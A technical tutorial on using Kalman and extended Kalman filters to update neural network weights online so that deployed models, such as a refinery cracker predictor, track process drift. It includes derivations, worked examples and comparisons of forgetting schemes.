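# Updating neural network weights online with Kalman filters to track drift, and the risks of unchecked adaptation

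## Drift in deployed models and the Kalman filter for a single number

A refinery can use a neural network to predict the product flows of its catalytic cracker, the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as naphtha and liquefied petroleum gas. The network takes in the unit's present state, the feed rate, the valve positions and the outside temperature, and forecasts flows, temperatures and pressures. These forecasts depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the forecasts match a record of past operation, and the weights then usually stay fixed while the network is in use. But the cracker keeps changing as heat exchangers foul and valves begin to leak, so the forecasts get worse.

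One remedy is to keep correcting the weights during use, after every new measurement. The Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, can do this systematically if one treats the weights as the quantity to estimate. The danger is that a bad measurement changes the weights by the same rule as a good one.

Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, measured how much harm such changes do in a simulated cracker. Their network predicts 31 variables from the state of the unit and 15 outside inputs, and they built it from nine days of normal operation. They measured its mean squared error, scaled so that always guessing the average would score about 1 in normal operation. The error was 0.20 on normal data held back from training. With the weights left unchanged, it rose to 0.78 with a fouling heat exchanger and to 58 with a higher pressure drop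 in the unit, but only to 0.23 with a less efficient condenser.

### Inputs, relation and measurements

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives, or in the relation between inputs and outputs. Some definitions are narrower. Hammond and colleagues restrict the term to changes in the plant's physical parameters that are slow enough that a short training record hardly shows them. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) excludes foreseeable changes, such as summer heat. But a network trained only on winter data may well fail in July even though the heat is foreseeable, so the wider definition is more useful to someone who has to keep a model accurate.

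*Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland, 2022) gives a small example that separates the two parts of the definition. The output is y = ax + b, where a = 1, b starts at 0 and the inputs x initially average 0. The average output rises to 3 if the average input rises to 3 while a and b stay fixed, or if b rises to 3 while the average input stays at 0. The outputs alone therefore cannot show which change occurred. Researchers call the change in the inputs virtual drift and the change in the relation between inputs and outputs real drift.

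Anyone who also records x can detect the first change without any true outputs. More generally, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), changes in the inputs can be detected without labels (the true outputs), whereas detecting changes in the relation typically requires them. Hotvedt and colleagues ran a statistical test on the inputs from nine oil wells. The test flagged a shift after about two weeks in two wells, and only after about five months in two others.

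A change in the inputs does no harm if the fitted line is right everywhere. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes a case where it does harm, because the inputs move into a region that the earlier data covered only thinly and expose errors the model had from the start. Both kinds of drift can occur together, and in an oil well they plausibly do. As the reservoir empties, the pressure falls and engineers open the choke valve further to keep production up, which changes the inputs. Meanwhile, sand wears down the equipment, so the same pressures and valve opening give a different flow. Hotvedt and colleagues believe that the inputs account for most of the drift in their field, though they concede that the two kinds are hard to separate.

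A measurement fault can change the data even when the plant has not changed. A flow meter that starts to read 3 units too high produces exactly the same numbers as a move of b from 0 to 3. In one scenario, Hammond and colleagues simulated a drifting sensor on the heavy naphtha flow, and their updated network came to predict the false readings.

### Three ways to maintain a model

Retraining trains the model again from newly initialised weights. This discards whatever the old weights had captured, so the data set must be broad enough to recover it. Fine-tuning continues gradient training from the current weights, here on a window of recent data. Gradient training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Online updating changes the weights after each new observation while the model is in use.

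In trials on the simulated cracker, Hammond and colleagues began fine-tuning when the error crossed a threshold, then made 50 training passes over at most the last 50 minutes of data. Their online method made one correction per observation and needed no stored window of data. Fine-tuning therefore requires someone to decide when to start, how long to train and which data still count as recent. Online updating removes those decisions, but it lets every individual measurement change the weights.

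All of this assumes that the true outputs become available. In a refinery with flow meters they arrive almost at once, although a forecast 60 steps ahead can't be checked until 60 steps later. In other plants they arrive late and at irregular intervals. Sometimes they never arrive, because there is no meter or because measuring the output would cost too much. Updating a deployed model on unlabelled inputs alone is called test-time adaptation. It is harder because the inputs do not in general reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outputs.

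Hotvedt and colleagues show how much the timing matters, using five years of data from 10 North Sea wells. Each well had a flow meter that gave a reading about once a day or more often. Engineers also tested each well by sending its flow through a separator, which gave a more accurate measurement, but these tests were sometimes months apart. With both sources of data, a plain neural network had an average error of 12.4 percent when retrained every six months, 10.5 percent when retrained every two weeks, and 3.2 percent when updated after each observation. With the well tests alone, the corresponding errors were 40.7, 31.1 and 31.4 percent, so online updating had no advantage over retraining every two weeks.

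The timing of the measurements does not explain the whole gap, because the trial with well tests alone covered a later period and had far less training data. The 3.2 percent is also partly due to the wells being steady. When readings came daily, a rule that repeated the last measured flow beat nearly all of the retrained models.

In the same study, Hotvedt and colleagues had to decide how far a single observation should move the weights, which is the question the Kalman filter addresses. Ideally, they point out, the previous step would supply both the current estimate of the weights and its variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Their training method yields only the estimate, so they used a fixed number of small gradient steps of a preset size, 20 steps for the neural network. This is a poor fit for irregular well tests, because a test three days after the last one probably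 calls for a small correction and a test three months later for a large one.

### The Kalman filter for one unknown number

Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, introduced a filter that carries the missing variance along from step to step. The line y = ax + b is enough to show how it works. Suppose that a is known and that b is unknown and may be moving. Subtracting ax from an observed output leaves b plus the measurement error, so every observation amounts to a noisy measurement of b. (In a neural network, thousands of weights take the place of b.)

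The filter stores the current estimate of b and the variance P of that estimate, which is its expected squared error. The engineer supplies the measurement noise R, which is the variance of the errors in the observed outputs, and the process noise Q, which is the variance that b may gain between steps because the plant is changing.

Each cycle begins with a prediction. Since nothing indicates which way b will move, the estimate stays where it is, but the uncertainty grows:

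P⁻ = P + Q

Here P⁻ is the variance just before the new measurement. The measurement then gives the innovation e, the observed output minus the predicted output. The Kalman gain K is the fraction of the innovation that goes into the estimate:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × e

new P = (1 − K) × P⁻

Suppose the predicted value of b is 10, with variance 4, and the measurement is 12, with noise variance 1. The innovation is 2. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6, and the new variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The estimate moves most of the way to the measurement because the measurement is more reliable than the prediction, and the new estimate is more certain than either.

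The value 0.8 is the one that makes the new variance as small as possible. After the correction, the error in the estimate equals (1 − K) times the old error plus K times the measurement error. If these two errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum is

(1 − K)² × P⁻ + K² × R

A plain average of 10 and 12 (K = 0.5) has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the prediction (K = 1, variance 1). With K = 0.8, the variance is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Setting the derivative of the variance with respect to K to zero gives the formula for the gain.

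Chiani, Petris and Win (2026), in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, reach the same equations by least squares. They treat the prediction and the measurement as two noisy readings of one quantity and weight each by the inverse of its variance, here 1/4 and 1. The errors must average zero and have known variances, but they need not be normally distributed, contrary to what many textbook presentations suggest. Under these conditions, no other unbiased linear combination of prediction and measurement has a smaller error variance. If the errors are also normally distributed, no estimate of any kind has a smaller mean squared error.

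If b drifts with process noise Q = 0.2, the variance rises from 0.8 to 1.0 before the next measurement, and the next gain is 1.0 / (1.0 + 1) = 0.5. A second reading of 11 would give an innovation of −0.6 and lower the estimate from 11.6 to 11.3.

With Q at zero the second gain would have been 0.44, which is not very different, but the difference grows with each measurement. Without process noise the gain at the nth measurement in this example is 1 / (n + 0.25), so the tenth measurement moves the estimate by less than a tenth of the innovation and the hundredth by about a hundredth. The filter is then a running average in which the starting guess counts as a quarter of a measurement. Sabatini (2026), in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?*, presents the ordinary sample mean as the special case of a Kalman filter with zero process noise. Averaging over the whole past is right when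 b is constant but works badly when b moves. With Q = 0.2 the gain levels off at about 0.36, so later measurements keep their influence.

Process noise also handles irregular gaps between measurements, which were the difficulty with the well tests. If ten steps pass without a measurement, the variance grows from 0.8 to 2.8 and the next gain is 0.74 instead of 0.5, without anyone choosing a new step size. An engineer still has to choose Q, and Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, explain why it is harder to set than R. The engineer can usually find R by taking sample measurements before the filter goes into operation, but usually cannot directly observe the process whose movements Q describes.

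The filter computes each step from the last estimate, its variance and the new measurement. It does not need to store older data, which is a large part of its appeal for a model in continuous use. The formula for the variance P does not include the measured value, and this matters when the data are doubtful. In the first step of the example, the prediction variance and the noise variance add up to 5, so an innovation of about 2 in either direction is ordinary. A reading of 30 would have given an innovation of 20. The gain would still have been 0.8, so the estimate would have jumped to 26, and its variance would still have been 0.8.

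## Network weights as the state of an extended Kalman filter

In the line y = ax + b, the filter tracked a single number, and raising that number by 0.2 raised the output by 0.2. A neural network has many weights, and its output does not change in proportion to them. The variance P becomes a matrix to cover all the weights. An extended Kalman filter (EKF) handles the curved response by replacing the network with a linear approximation at each step.

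### The model and what it assumes

Write all the weights as one list, w. The model has two equations:

w = w one step earlier + process noise, with covariance Q

y = h(w, x) + measurement noise, with covariance R

Here h(w, x) is the network's output for weights w and input x. The equation for w describes a random walk, as the filter assumed for b. Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Rank Extended Kalman Filtering for Online Learning of Neural Networks*, use a variant that first multiplies the old weights by a factor of at most 1. A factor below 1 keeps the variance of the random walk from growing without limit.

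The equation for y makes the stronger assumption that some setting of the weights reproduces the plant exactly, apart from noise. Rivals and Personnaz (1998), in *A recursive algorithm based on the extended Kalman filter*, state this assumption and add that it is not necessarily true. A small network may fit a fouled exchanger badly at any setting of its weights. The filter has no separate term for that misfit, so it treats it partly as noise and partly as error in the weights, which it then adjusts.

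### One update, step by step

Let ŵ be the current estimate of the weights and P⁻ its covariance after the filter has added Q. The diagonal of P⁻ holds the variance of each weight. The other entries hold the covariances, which are positive if the errors in two weights tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to differ in sign. P has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is very large for a large network.

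When a measurement arrives, the filter linearises the network around ŵ:

h(w, x) ≈ h(ŵ, x) + H(w − ŵ)

H is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. It has one row per output and one column per weight. Backpropagation computes each row in one backward pass.

With this approximation, the innovation becomes

e = y − h(ŵ, x) ≈ H(w − ŵ) + measurement error

So the innovation mixes errors in the weights with error in the measurement. If the two are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

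S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

The term H P⁻ Hᵀ, where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged, is the part of the prediction's uncertainty that comes from uncertainty in the weights. With the single number b, H was 1, so S was P⁻ + R.

The filter now has to infer the errors in the weights, which it cannot observe, from the innovation, which it can. The best linear guess of one quantity from another is their covariance divided by the variance of the observed one. The covariance between the weight errors and the innovation is P⁻Hᵀ, so the gain is

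K = P⁻ Hᵀ / S

The rest follows as before:

new w = ŵ + K e

new P = P⁻ − K H P⁻

A weight receives a large correction if it is uncertain and the output depends strongly on it. It can also receive a correction through its covariance with other weights, even if the output hardly depends on it at this input. The term that the filter subtracts from P⁻ reduces uncertainty only for the combination of weights that the measurement gives information about.

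If the network has several outputs, S is a matrix, and the filter multiplies by its inverse instead of dividing by S. Singhal and Wu (1989) point out in *Training Multilayer Perceptrons with the Extended Kalman Algorithm* that S has one row per output, however many weights the network has. For the cracker network, which has 31 outputs, the filter would invert a 31 by 31 matrix at each step.

The formula for the new P still does not include the innovation. The innovation affects P only at later steps, because it changes the weights at which the filter computes the next H.

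### A network with two weights

The network y = w2 tanh(w1 x) is small enough to work through by hand. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, each weight has variance 0.1, the covariance between them is zero, and R = 0.1. The input is x = 1 and the observed output is 1.2.

Since tanh(0.5) = 0.462, the network predicts 0.924 and the innovation is 0.276. The derivative with respect to w1 is w2 x (1 − tanh²(w1 x)) = 1.573, and the derivative with respect to w2 is tanh(w1 x) = 0.462. Then

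S = 0.1 × (1.573² + 0.462²) + 0.1 = 0.369

K = 0.1 × (1.573, 0.462) / 0.369 = (0.427, 0.125)

The new weights are w1 = 0.5 + 0.427 × 0.276 = 0.618 and w2 = 2 + 0.125 × 0.276 = 2.035. The linear approximation gives a new prediction of 1.125 at x = 1, but the network's output is 1.118 because tanh flattens as w1 grows. The difference is tiny compared with the assumed measurement error, which has a standard deviation of about 0.32.

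So far the filter has only taken a gradient step. The weights started with equal variances and no covariance, so the correction is proportional to the derivatives, and the filter sets only the step size (0.1 / 0.369 = 0.27). Unlike gradient descent, the filter also updates P. The variance of w1 has fallen from 0.1 to 0.033 and that of w2 only to 0.094, and the two weights now have a covariance of −0.020. The covariance is negative because the measurement depends only on the weights' joint effect on the output. If w1 is higher than 0.618, then w2 is probably lower than 2.035, because otherwise the output at x = 1 would be too high.

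Now let a second measurement arrive at x = 4, with y = 1.7 and no process noise in between. The network predicts 2.006, which is too high. The derivatives are 0.229 for w1 and 0.986 for w2, both positive, so a gradient step would lower both weights. For the filter, the entry of P⁻Hᵀ that belongs to w1 is

0.033 × 0.229 − 0.020 × 0.986 = −0.012

This is negative, so the filter lowers w2 and raises w1. Without the covariance, it would have lowered both. The table compares the filter's step with a plain gradient step sized to give the same correction at x = 4.

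| | w1 | w2 | Prediction at x = 4 | Prediction at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second measurement | 0.618 | 2.035 | 2.006 | 1.118 |
| After the filter's step | 0.637 | 1.888 | 1.865 | 1.063 |
| After the gradient step | 0.586 | 1.900 | 1.865 | 1.002 |

At x = 1, where the measured output was 1.2, the gradient step moves the prediction twice as far from the measurement as the filter's step does. The tanh curve is nearly flat at x = 4, so w1 has little effect on the output there. At x = 1 it has a large effect, and a higher w1 makes up for part of the fall in w2. The filter no longer has the first measurement, but the covariance retains enough information from it to protect the earlier correction.

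### Classification

All of this assumes the output is a quantity such as a flow, whereas a classifier outputs probabilities and the observation is a class. Singhal and Wu handled this by giving each class its own output, with a target of 0.9 for members of that class and −0.9 for everything else, and treating the targets as ordinary measurements.

*Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) adapts the extended Kalman filter to classification by redefining two terms. The innovation becomes a vector with 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others, minus the predicted probabilities. The observation noise covariance R becomes the covariance that this vector of 1s and 0s would have if the predicted probabilities were right. With two classes, R is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of them. With more than two, the filter leaves one class out, because its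 probability follows from the rest and including it would make R impossible to invert. The other equations stay the same.

R then depends on the network's confidence instead of the engineer's choice, which is a weakness if the network is overconfident. For a prediction of 0.99, R is 0.0099. If such cases turn out positive only 90 percent of the time, the actual variance is 0.09, about nine times as large.

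### The link with natural gradient descent

The step from ŵ to the new weights can also be written with the new P in place of the gain:

new w = ŵ − (new P) × (gradient of the loss)

The loss here is e²/2R or, for a classifier, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the observed class. For w1 in the two-weight example, the formula gives (0.033 × 1.573 − 0.020 × 0.462) / 0.1 = 0.427, the same gain as before. Ollivier proves that the formula holds for every update of the extended Kalman filter, with or without process noise. The filter uses a matrix in place of the single learning rate of ordinary gradient descent.

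*Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (Hager, Nebendahl and colleagues, 2026) uses this to relate the filter to familiar training methods. If P keeps only its diagonal, each weight has its own step size, much as in Adam, a widely used training algorithm. If the diagonal entries are also equal, and R is the same for every output, the filter's step approximates plain gradient descent.

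Natural gradient descent also multiplies the gradient by a matrix, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly the predicted distribution of outputs responds to small changes in the weights. One benefit is that the units of the weights stop mattering. Expressing w2 in thousandths would alter how a plain gradient step changes the network, but not how a natural gradient step does.

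The filter arrives at the same matrix through a second form of its update for P:

(new P)⁻¹ = (P⁻)⁻¹ + Hᵀ R⁻¹ H

The term added to the inverse of P at each update is the Fisher information of the latest observation. Without process noise, the inverse of P after t observations is the sum of its starting value and t such terms, or t + 1 times the average of these t + 1 matrices. Multiplying the gradient by P is therefore the same as multiplying it by the inverse of the average Fisher matrix and using a learning rate of 1/(t + 1).

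Ollivier's theorem shows that this match is exact at every step, for any differentiable network, under several conditions. The weights must be constant and Q must be zero. The natural gradient method must use 1/(t + 1) both as its learning rate and as the rate at which it averages in new Fisher information. Its Fisher matrix must start as the inverse of the filter's initial P, and it must update this matrix before the weights. The noise must belong to an exponential family, such as the normal distributions with known variance or the categorical distributions, and the network's output must be the mean of the distribution. Common shortcuts, such as computing the Fisher matrix from the observed output alone instead of averaging over all the outputs the model allows, make the match approximate.

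The condition that Q is zero rules out drift, which is the reason for updating a deployed model. Ollivier extends the result to larger and constant learning rates, but only for process noise proportional to P. Hager and colleagues add the same process noise to every network weight, a case these theorems don't cover. They describe their update as mathematically equivalent to natural gradient descent. Their filter still multiplies the gradient by P, but its P is no longer exactly an inverse Fisher matrix.

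We can also infer little about accuracy from the equivalence. Both algorithms rely on the same derivatives at the same weights, so both perform poorly where the linear approximation is poor.

### Early work

Singhal and Wu, of Bell Communications Research, wanted to train networks faster, not to track drift. They treated the right weights as constant, with no process noise, and passed up to 2,000 times through the same 1,000 examples. In one test problem, the network had to tell whether two inputs had the same sign. The filter never found the correct regions with two hidden nodes, but it did from 6 of 10 random starting points with three and from 9 of 10 with four. Gradient descent failed in every trial.

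The comparison probably overstates the filter's advantage. The gradient method used one fixed learning rate of 0.1 and left out momentum, a standard way to speed up training. The paper also compares the number of passes through the data rather than computing time, although Singhal and Wu acknowledge that each pass of the filter takes more computation.

Puskorius and Feldkamp, at Ford, developed a decoupled filter that ignores the covariances between separate groups of weights. According to *Training neural networks using sequential extended Kalman filtering*, this preserves the training advantages of the full filter with less storage and computation. In *Extensions and enhancements of decoupled extended Kalman filter training* (1997), they called it the backbone of much of their applied research over the previous six years. One extension in that paper keeps the weights within a set range,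 so that a trained network can run in fixed-point arithmetic. They later wrote the chapter on training in the book *Kalman Filtering Neural Networks*.

### Networks that assist a filter

Other methods also combine neural networks with Kalman filters, but the filter's state is a physical quantity, such as a vehicle's position, rather than the network's weights. In KalmanNet, a recurrent neural network computes the filter's gain. Other networks adjust a filter's Q and R, or predict the errors of an inertial navigation system while satellite signals are missing. The weights in these designs usually come from earlier training, and the filter keeps no covariance for them.

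Hager and colleagues put an aircraft's position and a neural network's weights into one state. The aircraft finds its position by comparing the magnetic field it measures with a map of the field from the Earth's crust. The aircraft's own field is typically ten to a hundred times as strong as the crust's, so a small network learns this interference during the flight. Each innovation corrects the position and the weights together, in proportions that depend on P.

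The magnetic reading is ambiguous, because either a wrong position or a wrong model of the interference can explain it. In a simplified simulation of a vehicle on a plane, the network gave worse positions when it received every input that affected the interference, including position, than when it received only the magnetometer reading. Hager and colleagues attribute this to redundant inputs and to the difficulty of learning from more inputs with a small network. Their analysis also shows that making the network more complex without giving it more information raises the lowest uncertainty about position that any unbiased estimator could achieve.

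### What linearisation can break

The optimality of the linear Kalman filter does not carry over to an extended filter. P is only an approximate covariance, and Singhal and Wu note that even the estimates can "only loosely be termed conditional means". Rivals and Personnaz add that there are no established conditions under which the method converges. (Rounding errors can damage P too, but that is a separate problem.)

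Small steps cause little error, as the gap between 1.125 and 1.118 shows. If the first measurement had been 12 instead of 1.2, however, the gain would have been the same and the weights would have jumped to w1 = 5.22 and w2 = 3.39. The linear approximation then gives an output of 9.0, but the network gives 3.39 because tanh cannot exceed 1. P would still show a variance of 0.033 for w1, as if its value were now fairly certain.

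The next measurement does not repair this. At w1 = 5.22 and x = 1 the tanh curve is almost flat, and the derivative with respect to w1 is 0.0004. If a correct reading of 1.2 follows at x = 1, the filter lowers w2 to 2.33 but raises w1 further, to 5.45, because their covariance is still negative. In the filter for b, every later reading pulled the estimate back after a wild one, but here a single large step can move a weight to a region where later readings do little to correct it.

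Both derivatives are also zero if w1 and w2 both start at zero. The gain is then zero, however large the innovation. Small random starting weights avoid this.

Linearisation also means that the best R need not equal the actual variance of the measurement noise. Rivals and Personnaz trained a network with five hidden neurons on 200 noisy points from a smooth curve, lowering R over many passes through the data. The mean squared error on new points was 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ when R ended at the true noise variance, but about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, close to the noise variance, when R fell practically to zero. A plausible reason is that lowering R gives more influence to the later passes, which linearise around better weights. A deployed model processes each measurement only once, so this result does not justify setting R near zero in that case.

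Work on filters that need less computation often omits the error from linearisation. *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) derives a bound on the error that its compressed covariance adds at each step, but the bound excludes linearisation error.

To prevent large early steps, which can lead to a poor local minimum, Rivals and Personnaz recommend starting with variances of about a hundredth of R. In the two-weight example, where the variances started equal to R, this would have reduced the first change in w1 from 0.118 to 0.004. Hager and colleagues instead started their simulation from random weights with variances 100,000 times R, and even a small network kept the position close to the true path. Rivals and Personnaz assume inputs and outputs scaled to a standard range, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their advice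 also concerns networks that start from random weights, whose first derivatives are nearly meaningless. A deployed network starts from trained weights, so its derivatives are informative from the first update and become unreliable mainly when the plant changes abruptly.

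## How process noise and forgetting set the speed of adaptation

The starting variances mainly affect the first updates. Each measurement removes some variance, so the later speed of adaptation depends on how much variance the filter adds back between measurements. Engineers can add it as process noise or by discounting old data in other ways. These methods differ most when the inputs don't test some combinations of weights.

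### Why a filter without process noise stops learning

With Q at zero, the filter's estimate of the single number b is nearly a running average of all its readings. Suppose b holds steady for 1,000 measurements and then a leaking valve raises it by 3. The estimate takes another 1,000 measurements to cover half the rise and 9,000 to cover 90 percent of it. P keeps shrinking even though the estimate is wrong. If b instead climbs steadily from the start, the estimate trails by about half of the total climb, so the gap keeps growing.

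Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, tried several values of Q on a quadratic curve whose coefficients occasionally jumped to new random values. The filter kept too much of the old coefficients when Q was near zero. When Q was large, it adapted quickly but was liable to overreact to noise.

Process noise can help even when the problem being learned doesn't change. In another experiment, Duran-Martin trained a small neural network on a fixed two-class problem from 100 random starting points. With the process noise Q at zero, median accuracy stayed near 100 percent for about 200 steps and then declined, but with Q at 0.00001 per weight it settled near 100 percent. Duran-Martin attributes the decline to numerical instability, so the result is a reason to keep Q above zero but is little help in deciding how fast a filter should adapt.

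### The steady gain

With Q above zero, the variance settles at the level where each measurement removes exactly what Q adds. Let M be the variance just before a measurement at that level. The measurement reduces it to MR / (M + R), and the process noise restores it:

M = MR / (M + R) + Q

Multiplying by M + R and cancelling MR on both sides gives M² − QM − QR = 0, so

M = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2

K = M / (M + R)

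With R = 1, a Q of 0.01 gives M = 0.105 and a gain of about 0.095. A Q of 1 gives M = 1.618 and a gain of 0.618.

The two formulas combine into K² / (1 − K) = Q/R, so the gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R. For small gains, K is roughly the square root of that ratio. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times as much process noise, so an error in guessing Q causes a smaller relative error in the gain. In a neural network, H changes with the input, so there is no single steady gain, but a similar balance holds for combinations of weights that regularly affect the output.

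### Lag and noise

Now let b rise by d at every step. Each measurement removes a fraction K of the prediction error, and then b moves again:

next error = (1 − K) × error + d

This settles at a standing error of d/K. A larger gain reduces it, but also lets more measurement noise into the estimate. The variance V caused by this noise satisfies V = (1 − K)²V + K²R, so V = KR / (2 − K). The table lists the mean squared error in predicting b, which is V plus the squared standing error, for R = 1.

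| Q | Gain | Standing error, d = 0.1 | Variance from noise | Mean squared error, d = 0.1 | Mean squared error, d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.358 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

For the slow drift, the smallest gain in the table is the best. For the fast drift the best gain is about 0.31, which requires a Q of about 0.13. (Fine-tuning has a similar trade-off in the length of its data window.)

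That value of Q is surprisingly large compared with the squared step, which is 0.01 if b moves by 0.1 per step. Q has to be larger because the steps of a steady drift all go the same way, while those of a random walk partly cancel. Over 100 steps, a random walk with Q = 0.01 typically moves by about 1, whereas b moves by 10. A fouling heat exchanger probably behaves more like the steady drift, so setting Q to the squared step would make the filter too slow.

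With Q = 0.01, the filter computes a prediction variance of 0.105, far below the actual mean squared error of 1.16. The error does show up in the innovations, which average 1.05 instead of zero, although a slow sensor bias produces the same pattern. Adding the rate of drift to the state as a second unknown removes the standing error for a steady drift, but the filter then has to estimate one more quantity from the same noisy data.

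### Other ways to discount old data

The filter can divide P by a forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, instead of adding Q, so that P⁻ = P/λ. For the single number b, the gain then settles at 1 − λ, and a measurement from n steps ago has λⁿ times the weight of the newest one. Dividing by λ is the same as adding process noise proportional to P, and Ollivier's theorems on natural gradient descent cover this case.

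In *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2024) make the weights decay towards a prior, a distribution that describes the weights before any data arrive. At each step they multiply the weights by a coefficient γ between 0 and 1 and add noise with variance (1 − γ²)σ², where σ² is the prior variance. With γ = 1 the weights stay constant, and with γ = 0 the filter starts again from the prior.

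They contrast this with Bayesian forgetting, which mixes the current distribution of the weights with the prior by averaging their inverse variances. In their setting, the computation per step for this mixing grows with the cube of the number of features that feed the last layer, whereas for the decay rule it grows with the square.

The differences are easiest to see when data stop arriving. The settings below all give a gain of about 0.09 to 0.10 in regular operation with R = 1. The variance starts at about 0.095, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 5.

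| Rule | Variance before the next measurement | Variance after 100 steps without data | Estimate after those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, Q = 0.01 | P + Q | 1.1 | Unchanged |
| Forgetting factor, λ = 0.905 | P/λ | About 2,000 | Unchanged |
| Decay towards the prior, γ = 0.999 | γ²P + (1 − γ²)σ² | 0.98 | 10 percent closer to 0 |
| Bayesian forgetting, γ = 0.905 | 1 / (γ/P + (1 − γ)/σ²) | 5.0 | Almost 0 |

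With the forgetting factor, the next measurement would replace the estimate almost completely. Both rules that use a prior keep the variance at or below 5, but they pull the estimate towards the prior mean, even when data are plentiful. In this example, the decay rule settles about 1 percent short of the true value of b.

A prior mean of zero makes sense for a layer that starts untrained. In a deployed network, it would gradually erase the results of training, so it is better to let only the deviations from the trained weights decay.

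A single constant rate also works poorly if a plant both drifts slowly and changes abruptly. Duran-Martin combines gradual decay for the slow changes with an occasional reset to the prior for the abrupt ones.

### Weights that the inputs do not test

A plant can produce plenty of data and still leave some weights undetermined. For example, a filter might estimate both a and b in the line y = ax + b. Each starts with variance 0.1, R is 1, and the plant runs at x = 1 for 1,000 steps. Every output is a + b plus noise, so the data determine the sum but not whether the slope is high and the intercept low, or the reverse.

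With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the filter still divides all of P by 0.99 at each step. New measurements keep the variance of a + b small, but they don't constrain the direction in which a rises and b falls by the same amount, so the variance in that direction grows from 0.1 to about 2,300.

Suppose the estimates are still right when x moves to 1.1, and the next reading is 1 unit too high, an ordinary error when R is 1. The filter raises a by 9.2 and lowers b by 9.2. The prediction at x = 1 hardly changes, but the prediction at x = 3 rises by about 18. Control engineers call the growth in P covariance wind-up. It can happen even if every earlier prediction was accurate, because the formula for P does not include the innovation.

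Random-walk noise that gives the same gain at x = 1 does much less damage. The variance in the untested direction reaches only 0.15, and the same error raises a by 0.013. But this variance also grows without limit, so staying at one operating point for long enough can still cause trouble.

A simple remedy is to cap the variance. A cap of 1 in the untested direction would limit the change in *a* to about 0.05. Directional forgetting instead discounts old information only in the directions tested by the new measurement. The variance in the untested direction then stays at 0.1, and *a* changes by 0.01.

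Both remedies have drawbacks. If the slope changed while x stayed at 1, the old information about it was out of date and a larger variance was appropriate, so a filter with directional forgetting would correct the slope too slowly. Data from x = 1 alone cannot show whether the slope changed, so the engineer has to judge how far the untested weights could plausibly have moved.

### Learning the forgetting rate from the stream

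In their preprint, Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2023) learn γ from the data. Their filter tracks only the last layer of an image classifier. When a label arrives, the method takes one gradient step on γ in the direction that would have made that label more probable. It then applies the new γ and makes the usual Kalman correction. If the classifier suddenly starts doing badly, γ tends to fall and the filter discounts the past more heavily. A false label can also lower γ, just before the filter learns from that label.

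They tested the method in a single pass over CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One stream presented the images in random order, and the other presented ten groups of ten classes, one group after another, without announcing the changes. The method predicted the classes of each batch of ten images before learning from it. The table gives the average accuracy of these predictions in percent. Replay means training also reuses stored earlier examples.

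| Layers below the last | Stream | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | Learned γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, random | Random order | 10.9 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Fixed, random | Grouped | 12.1 | 31.9 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuned | Random order | 16.4 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned | Grouped | 44.5 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Fine-tuned with replay | Random order | 18.5 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Fine-tuned with replay | Grouped | 51.6 | 55.5 | 55.5 |

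Most of the gain on the grouped stream came from having any forgetting. Learning γ raised accuracy by less than one point compared with fixing it at 0.999, and not at all with replay. But learning γ also worked well on the stream in random order, where fixed forgetting lowered accuracy in two of the three settings. Outside baselines were available only for that stream. The replay methods ER and ER++ scored 13.6 and 18.5 percent, and ACE scored 14.4 percent. ER++ used much more replay than the filter did.

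The grouped stream also favours forgetting. A class never returns once its group has passed, so a classifier would not be penalised for losing all its knowledge of earlier groups. This matters for a plant that returns to old operating conditions every winter, and Titsias and colleagues explicitly exclude the loss of old knowledge from the scope of their work.

A more natural test was to predict which of 713 locations each of about 37 million photographs came from, taking the photographs in chronological order. The learned γ beat every fixed value tested. When training started from scratch, the filter without replay matched ordinary online gradient training with replay.

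### Learning the rate before deployment

Levy, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, choose Q and R before the vehicle sets off. Their model combines equations for the vehicle's motion with a neural network that corrects the tyre forces. The network has several sets of last-layer weights, and the filter adjusts only how they are mixed and the last layer's biases. The motion is linear in these parameters, so an ordinary Kalman filter with random-walk noise is enough. The filter updates them five times a second.

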